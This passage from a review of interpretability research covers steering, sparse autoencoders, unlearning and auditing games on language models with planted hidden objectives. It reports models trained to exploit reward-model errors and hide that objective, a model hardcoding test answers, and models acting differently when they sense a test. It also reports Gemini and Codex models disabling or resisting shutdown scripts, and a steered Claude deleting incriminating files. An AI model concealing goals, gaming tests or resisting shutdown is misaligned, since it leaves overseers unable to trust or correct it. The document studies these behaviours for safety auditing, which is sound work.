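Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models specifically to follow prompts. That would be a good objection if the aim were to reward ingenuity, but for someone who just wants to change a model's behaviour, this training is the reason to try a prompt first. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that this matters for most practical uses.

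Steering can do some jobs that prompting can't. For example, a user may be able to talk a model out of an instruction from its developer, but can't remove a vector that the developer adds to its activations. Wu, Yu and their co-authors tested this with 20 rules that models were supposed to obey while the user told them not to. On the 27B model, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.275 and a RePS vector scored 0.734. On the 12B model, the scores were 0.427 and 0.870. A model that is better at following instructions also more readily follows an instruction to ignore earlier ones.

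Without an attack, prompting kept concepts out of responses better than the steering vector did, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B model. The vector's advantage also depended on the kind of attack. Against prompts filled with examples of rule-breaking, putting the developer's instruction after the user's message worked about as well as the vector, though the model sometimes revealed that instruction.

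Steering can also be a research tool. If turning up a "baseball" latent makes the model write about baseball, the label isn't just a coincidence in the texts used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen value SAEs mainly for this, and describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in a product. Steering also allows experiments that would make little sense as prompts, such as reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

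These arguments support steering more than SAEs. A RePS vector is trained on labelled examples, which requires no understanding of the model. If the vector resists an attack that defeats a prompt, that is a reason to work on activations, but it is not evidence that an SAE's latents explain them.

### The ranking in 2026

Prompting has kept its lead on the larger models in these tests. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering in many languages, still summarises AxBench as showing that prompting generally does best. Jørgensen and Hansen's much-improved SAE results did not change this. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) develops steering that mimics what a prompt does.

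Learned methods have improved a great deal on small models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an AxBench score of 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, and 0.867 for a rival adapter. AxBench originally reported about 0.64 for LoRA on that model and at most 0.731 for prompting. Such a large change for nominally the same method shows how much results depend on tuning, and comparisons across papers with different set-ups are unreliable in any case.

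Sparse features have had some further success. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that teachers use. Its sparse method did best on five of the six by AxBench's scoring, but some margins were small, such as 1.399 against 1.389 on "Evaluate".

The ranking also depends on how much damage to fluency and instruction-following people will tolerate. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) counted only concepts for which every method's responses reached a minimum rating on both. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 made little difference. Raising it to 1.5 hurt the strongest steering methods most and cut the gap between methods, measured as improvement over the unsteered model, from 186 percentage points to 46. At 1.7, no concept passed for every method.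 AxBench's harmonic mean penalises damage but doesn't rule it out, and a company steering a product might need a strict minimum.

### Unlearning dangerous biology

Steering usually adds something to a model's output, while unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested unlearning with sparse autoencoders on two small Gemma models, using WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology.

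A model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so Farrell and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. This left 172 questions for the first model. They then chose the latents that fired most often on texts about bioweapons, after discarding any that fired on more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia text.

Setting a concept's latent to zero, the obvious way to remove the concept, did almost nothing. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, for example, a latent for natural selection and adaptation fired on the correct answer, A. With the latent at zero, the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Farrell and colleagues had to push the latent far below zero, to values it never takes in normal use. At about −20, the model gave C, a wrong answer, a probability above 0.99, whereas a person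 who had forgotten the answer might be unsure. The intervention worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options.

Farrell and colleagues used RMU as their baseline, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text and tries to preserve them on other text. They measured side effects by the model's accuracy on questions about unrelated subjects, like history and geography, and by its error on ordinary web text. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but seemed to add less error on web text. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve a lot to be competitive.

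A control experiment made the large negative change to a random latent whenever a chosen latent fired. In one of the two models, this worked much worse than changing the chosen latent. In the other it worked just as well, so in that model the SAE may have served only to detect dangerous topics, with any large enough disturbance producing the same effect. A linear probe could also detect those topics.

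Even a perfect version of this method would leave the knowledge in the weights. It might stop harmful answers from a model available only through a company's servers, but anyone with a copy of the model could switch the method off. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more positive about the approach.

### Code without regular expressions

The best-known success for SAEs in this area began at Benchify, a company that generates tests for software. It wanted a language model to write tests without regular expressions, compact patterns that programmers use to search text. Telling the model not to use them didn't work reliably, and repeating the instruction didn't seem to help. In *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B trained on Python code, which took only about nine hours on one A100 processor.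 Suppressing the latents for regular expressions made the model avoid using such expressions, with fewer side effects than the baselines.

This is close to what Casper had asked for, since the task came from outside interpretability and the researchers compared their method with others. Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, praised them for spotting the problem and correctly expecting interpretability to solve it. He doubted that a better prompt would have been enough, because he had run into similar trouble with prompts containing many instructions. But he gave about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with the dataset they built for their baseline probes. He also wanted to see whether Benchify would put the system into use.

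Smith and colleagues had this result in mind when they called most of the clear successes narrow or contrived. One reason is that "is a regular expression" is a simple concept with a distinctive appearance, which an SAE can probably capture easily. Harmful intent has no such appearance, so success with regular expressions is little evidence that SAEs would work for the concepts safety researchers most want to control.

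A simple program can also recognise a regular expression. One commenter asked why the company couldn't just check each line of code as the model wrote it, and have it retry any line that contained one. The reply was that the model might have to redo whole blocks of code, because by the time it writes a regular expression it may have skipped the preparation that another solution needs. That takes more computing, so steering could still be worthwhile. Steering would be more valuable for behaviour that no simple program can recognise, but success is also harder to measure there.

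### SAEBench

Most SAE researchers had judged new designs by two numbers: how well the SAE reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses. Taken far enough, this leads to absurd results. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, and would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent at a time while explaining nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a set of eight measures to check whether better reconstruction came with anything else:

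| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general latent has odd gaps because more specific latents have taken over some cases |
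| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city and leave the others alone |
| Unlearning | Farrell and colleagues' task |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents can rid a classifier of a bias |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one concept leaves classifiers for other concepts intact |

Feature absorption can occur, for example, when an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for "snake". The SAE can slightly reduce the sparsity penalty by activating only the "snake" latent on "snake" and encoding the initial S in it. The first latent then looks like a detector for initial S but fails on some words for no apparent reason. Someone who trusted its label would be wrong in those cases, even though the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

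The bias test builds on Marks's study of gender. The researchers train a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which profession and gender are correlated, so it partly learns gender. They then delete the latents most relevant to gender and measure how much better the classifier gets at recognising profession. This works only if a few latents contain most of the information about gender and little else.

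SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, of which 20 to 1,000 are active at a time on average. This range matters because many scores depend strongly on how many latents are active, so a new design might seem better than an old one just because someone tested it at a more favourable setting.

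Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better scores on the other measures. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which contains nested dictionaries and has to reconstruct the activation from the smaller ones as well as from the whole. It scored slightly worse on the traditional measures, reconstruction and sparsity, but it was better at separating concepts and did best on five of the eight measures overall: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that delete latents. Its advantage grew with dictionary size.

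Smith and colleagues later mentioned Matryoshka SAEs as a recent reason for optimism. But most of the tests on which these SAEs did well measure how neatly an SAE separates concepts, which is still some way from measuring performance on a task people need done. Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors describe two of these tests, sparse probing and feature absorption, as diagnostic. The benchmark also mainly compares SAEs with each other. Baselines without an SAE outperformed SAEs on several tasks, which the researchers kept so that the benchmark would cover a wide range of uses.

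## Auditing games on models with hidden objectives

In an auditing game, one group of researchers, the red team, trains a flaw into a model, and other groups, the blue teams, try to find it without knowing what it is. This imitates the situation of people who check a new model for misbehaviour, who often have no named concept to start from, whereas steering and unlearning start from one, such as weddings or hazardous biology. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study. Finding the trigger of a trojan in an image network is a similar exercise, but the flaw in an auditing game can be a general objective that shows up in many unrelated behaviours.

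### A model that plays to its graders

Companies train chat models partly on scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings of replies. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model could learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set out to build a model that behaves in whatever ways it has learned reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it to.

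The researchers started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalising advice to see a doctor. A language model wrote blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos that presented these errors as findings of an Oxford study, and the researchers trained Haiku on them. Then they trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other 5.

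The five held-out errors were a test of whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. It began to exploit these errors much more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also exploited errors that were first described to it in a prompt. When one of several news articles reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model tended to put code blocks into answers about the other articles. It did this less when the articles described the preferences of other judges, such as mathematicians.

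The researchers also trained the model not to admit that these errors influenced its replies. One of the 52 errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that make such an admission, and the training included prompts designed to elicit one.

### Four teams

Four blue teams had about three days to audit the model. The plan was to let them explore first and then show them one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The habit was one of the held-out errors, so the training data contained no examples of the model doing it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

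Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was a fabricated document about reward models. Finding one of these documents practically solved the game, because the team could then search for the rest or ask the model to list the errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | One SAE latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
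| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd replies, then SAE latents | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Odd replies, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1's auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The auditor then looked at which latents fired and at the training texts that activated them most strongly. For one latent, those texts included the fabricated documents.

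Team 3 had the model's weights but in practice only talked to the model. Its main technique was prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The team began replies with a private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and drew hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those words, but first found the relevant documents by luck, because the language model that wrote them kept reusing the name Carlos Mendoza. Marks and colleagues think the search would have worked immediately.

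Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model could describe the Oxford study and all 52 errors if someone asked about the study by name, but Team 4 never learned that the study existed. The team also could not rule out that the developers had trained each strange habit into the model separately. Since Team 3 succeeded without looking inside the model, the training data seem to have mattered more than the weights.

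### Whether the SAEs were needed

Team 1's 90-minute time is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the organisers picked out this team for being fast. They had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member, working in New York, found the documents before most of the Californian members had woken up. The organisers then made that person Team 1 and everyone who hadn't seen the solution Team 2. Team 2 had the same tools and took longer than the team without SAEs.

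Marks and colleagues then tried a simpler way to do what Team 1 had done: semantic search, in which a small language model turns every text into a vector and ranks the texts by how close they are to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the fabricated documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the model under investigation, so it can't reveal anything hidden in it. The SAE may only have matched a sentence about AI behaviour to documents about AI behaviour.

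This was part of a follow-up study of eight techniques, carried out by people who knew the answer:

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the data | Worked for "concerning behavior", but rarely for words describing a particular error |
| Semantic search of the data | Worked for queries about AI behaviour and for many descriptions of errors |
| Prefilling | With one prefill, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or training on human feedback |
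| Sampling in other voices | 1.2% of conversations with simulated users, and 11.4% of third-person texts about the assistant, revealed key facts |
| Looking at active latents | On Team 1's sentence, a relevant latent ranked 37th out of a million |
| Looking for latents that cause a behaviour | Found relevant latents, but only with settings that may not suit other models |
| Looking at latents active where the assistant's turn begins | Of 83 latents that were nearly always active there, two concerned reward-model errors |
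| Adding random noise to activations | Fewer than 1% of replies revealed the objective |

SAEs did better than semantic search in some cases. If an auditor searches using a conversation in which the model puts chocolate in an unsuitable dish, semantic search usually finds texts about cooking, not about reward models. Relevant SAE latents still fired on many of these examples, which suggests that SAEs can connect a behaviour to the training documents behind it even when the two look nothing alike.

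However, the researchers chose these examples with hindsight, and they thought to inspect the start of the assistant's turn only after noticing a relevant latent there. They had also trained the SAE on data that included the fabricated documents. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle provide real value in an audit, but that they would need more blind games to know whether it does in practice.

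### The open replication

Other researchers could not run those games on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has never released its weights. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and described the work in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same fabricated documents but a simpler training method, in which the model is shown pairs of replies and learns to prefer the one that exploits more errors. The new model also exploited the held-out errors.

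The model in the later study was much better at hiding its objective. Sampling in the voice of a user or a third person revealed the objective early in training, but almost never did so after the researchers trained the model to resist interrogation. An automated interrogator also failed, even when it could prefill the model's replies or was given the objective beforehand. The success of these techniques in the first study is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform against a model better trained to conceal its objective.

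An SAE showed more promise, even though it was trained on neither the flawed model nor the fabricated documents. The researchers looked at the 20 latents most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One fired when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used pointless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also fired on the fabricated documents.

An auditor might still have passed over this latent. In the original Llama it fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they don't know whether finding the latent would have helped a team.

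### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead, which starts afresh each time. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

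Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 documents that describe it. To teach the models not to confess, the researchers trained one of each pair to imitate discreet replies and the other with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions directly and worked better.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and usually has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any is right. The investigator makes 16 attempts at every model, so each set-up gets 896 runs.

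The researchers compared 13 set-ups. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its activations. The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), the logit lens (which translates activations into the words they would predict), and two kinds of steering. The researchers also made "scaffolded" versions of three black-box tools, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once.

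| Extra tool | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, simulated user turns, or plain text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user turns | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools did not beat the best black-box tools, even on the models where they helped most. On the easiest models, which learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. On both kinds of model with the stronger training, KTO, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancel.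 Honesty steering accounts for much of this result, and without it the other four tools would average about three points above chat alone.

SAEs helped with some behaviours. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 with SAEs, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that only praised Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user turns did, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

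The ranking of the tools depends partly on how the researchers trained the models. Text completion has a model continue a document, so it suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, and it succeeded on more than 80% of those. On KTO models that learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 lowered it.

Scaffolding also gave the black-box tools an advantage that has little to do with being black-box. Without it, the agent had to think up the prompts itself, and the three tools were useless. With it, the agent could give the tools a hint about what to explore, whereas the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles worked from 50 generic prompts. A white-box tool might do better if the agent could use it to follow up on its suspicions in the same way.

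### When a good tool doesn't help

Running the whole game each time would have cost too much during tool development, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues asked a judge how informative each tool's output was about the true behaviour of 12 of the models. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Suppose a tool's output points to the hidden behaviour 90% of the time. If the agent uses the tool in 40% of its runs, and draws the right conclusion from half of the useful outputs, the tool leads to the answer in only

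0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18%

of runs. It can even lower the overall success rate if it takes up time that the agent would have spent on something better.

All of these losses occurred in the experiments. Agents that could use text completion didn't use it in two thirds of their runs. Agents with Petri's transcripts questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

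The agents also struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The SAE found a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knows the hidden behaviour can see the connection, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Tests in which the judge already knows the hidden behaviour therefore make a tool look more useful than it is, because the judge only has to recognise a clue.

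The gap may be smaller for better investigators. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when the benchmark appeared, and stronger ones have come out since. But a stronger agent would also ask better questions in ordinary conversation, so it is unclear whether white-box tools would narrow the gap.

### Putting activations into words

A tool that describes activations in plain English might help if the difficulty with SAEs is working out what their latents mean. Activation oracles provide such descriptions by answering questions about activations. Researchers can train them only on examples whose correct answers they already know.

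Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error, ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbaliser has to put into the text whatever the reconstructor needs. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

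1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An uninformative text would score about 0, and the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the study scored 0.6–0.8.

A good score doesn't mean that a description is true, because a description can identify an activation without conveying what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with a similar method, in which a description was enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

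Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and that this did not improve with training. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, one NLA named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that people nevertheless treat the reconstruction score as the main test of whether an explanation is faithful.

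A description can also be true without telling an auditor anything new. The verbaliser first learns to summarise the text that produced an activation, so it might just be reconstructing that text, which an auditor can read anyway. A fair baseline is to give a language model the text itself and ask the same question.

Some of what natural language autoencoders (NLAs) report can't come from the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three models derived from the same original had each learned to hint at a different secret word. The models received identical text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each.

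Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared NLAs with direct prompting. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book appeared, or the native language of an essay's author. The model was given either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading the document. It did better with the descriptions than with the document for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, so its activations contained information that it couldn't put into an answer when given the document directly.

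But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the document alone, so an auditor who wanted to know these facts could ask Opus. The descriptions would be more valuable for facts about the model under study, which no other model can learn from the document.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a judge could tell from an NLA description if a hint had misled Qwen. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether the hint was to blame. Scores rose early in training, but neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved them further.

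The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests this more generally by asking an AI agent to predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents can consult activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs, while the baseline agent sees only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment of this kind by Karvonen and colleagues in which several such methods, including NLAs, did not improve on the transcript alone.

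Results from actual audits are more favourable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set AI agents to investigate the model that exploits reward-model errors, agents with NLAs found the cause of its behaviour more often than the baselines did. They could do this without the training data, whereas Team 4 had not managed to. The website AI Beat (2026) reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time, against less than 3% for other interpretability methods. If those figures are right, NLAs were a clear improvement but still failed most of the time. The figures also don't show how NLAs compare with scaffolded prompting, which did best in *AuditBench*.

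Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared natural language autoencoders with a black-box baseline at detecting emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The autoencoders beat the baseline but did worse than the best existing methods for comparing two versions of a model.

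### Models that notice a test

Auditors particularly want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better if it does. Developers usually look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but this measure can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned testing unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

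Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 didn't express. NLA descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. This is reassuring, but it tests the method only on average, because nobody knew whether the model had recognised a test in any single conversation.

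Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tried to supply the missing answers in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that write the sign § in their answer whenever they recognise an evaluation. Further training removed nearly all talk of testing from the model's reasoning on most datasets, but kept the sign in its answers. The sign then served as a label for each conversation.

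The model behaved roughly as intended. It wrote § in 99.7% of answers to exam questions from MMLU and in 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from HarmBench. When the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench rate rose to 94.3%. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset they tried.

They then tested whether interpretability methods could predict the sign from activations before it appeared. They built ten linear probes from the original model, so the probes had no information about what § meant. They also tried activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which uses an average of the later layers' effects to translate an activation into words, and measured how much weight fell on words about evaluation. These are the AUCs for the best version of each, read just before the model began to reason:

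| Dataset | Best probe | Best Jacobian Lens | Best activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Guessing gives 0.5, so no method worked on all four datasets. Even these figures overstate performance, because the researchers picked the best of many probes, readouts and positions after seeing the results. The BBH scores are especially uninformative because the BBH prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

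One probe direction had a median AUC of only 0.49, yet it was the best for steering. Adding it raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. In *AxBench*, by contrast, linear probes detected concepts well but steered badly.

The § sign is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had said it was answering a test question, but not on those where it had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. The second kind of awareness matters more for safety tests. On HarmBench, the original model voiced such suspicions in 14% of its reasoning. If the trained model still had them but didn't write §, a probe that correctly detected them would have scored lower.

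### Auditors who know there is something to find

These games measure only how often auditors find a flaw that exists. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behaviour, and *AuditBench* doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The four human teams knew that their model was supposed to do something concerning. A company auditing a new model has to allow for the possibility that nothing is wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit flags 90% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 flawed models and 19 sound ones, so about four in five alarms would be false.

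The flaws themselves may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* cites Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in its activations. A flaw that develops gradually from a wide mixture of data might leave no such trace. The model in the original game was also trained on documents that spelled out its objective, and the game's organisers doubt that real training data would be so explicit. The 56 models are not independent tests either, since they share one original model and 14 behaviours.

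Some audits have found faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The discovery supports the NLA's account, but an engineer could also have started by searching the data for English prompts with replies in other languages.

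## Whether task performance should decide

An engineer whose model keeps answering in Russian may not care whether the explanation comes from the model's activations or from a search of its training data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) turns this attitude into a research policy. Neel Nanda's team had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now wanted to work on whatever seemed most likely to help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team credited Casper, Greenblatt, Marks and others with making many of the same points earlier.

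The team recommends roughly this procedure:

1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would bring people closer to handling AGI safely. An example is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
2. Choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. Here it could be to suppress the behaviour in one current model. A proxy task is good if success on it would really make you believe that you were closer to the goal.
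3. Try the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probing, and reading the model's written reasoning.
4. Design a new method only if these fail, and compare it with them.

Starting with simple methods can end a project quickly. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through a list of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The researchers did not examine the model's activations at any point. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

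Under the policy, researchers may explore without a task for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for one that confirms what they found. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. So they let the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

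DeepMind's team thinks that even attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks should be judged by what they achieve on tasks, not by how closely an explanation approximates the network. The team says its work on SAEs progressed slowly in 2024, before it deprioritised them, because it measured reconstruction and sparsity instead of task performance.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

DeepMind's main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in some of Anthropic's alignment tests, but it also often said that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report published with the model, describes how the researchers investigated whether the two were connected.

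They collected 14 vectors that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE latents, with labels like "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One of these was the activation on "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation on "The following is a real scenario." They steered the model away from each vector in turn by giving α a negative value in the steering formula.

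The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Two other tests covered sabotaging research and financial crime:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered | Older Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
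| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model talk less about testing. Most of the vectors raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. Talk of testing fell by less and the model never misbehaved, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result.

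Google DeepMind's summary, that steering revealed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%, makes the result sound more like a measurement than it was. The 8% comes from the most effective of 14 vectors. If each vector had really raised the rate to 4%, and their results were independent, there would still be about an even chance of at least one reaching 8 out of 100. The rate also depends on the steering strength, which the researchers adjusted by hand to get the largest visible effects without garbling the output. The random latents are also a better control for the SAE latents than for the prompt-pair vectors, which varied in length.

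Another possible explanation is that a vector might combine awareness of testing with a tendency to behave well, in which case subtracting it would cause misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually comes first, so steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

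One way to check would be to train a model to behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, so researchers know beforehand what steering should reveal. Tim Hua, who described Anthropic's result on the Alignment Forum, had been training such models. A prompting baseline would also be useful. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked for Donnelly and colleagues, though a more suspicious model might not believe it.

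DeepMind's team also draws a lesson about simplicity. It says the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, despite all the work the field had put into SAEs. Results were more mixed in Anthropic's longer audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario over many turns. At least two vectors, including the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour in those audits.

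Anthropic concluded only that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, and that even when steered, the model generally behaved at least as well as its predecessors. That is still useful to know before releasing a model, and Anthropic could not have learned it from the unsteered tests.

### Three questions about one vector

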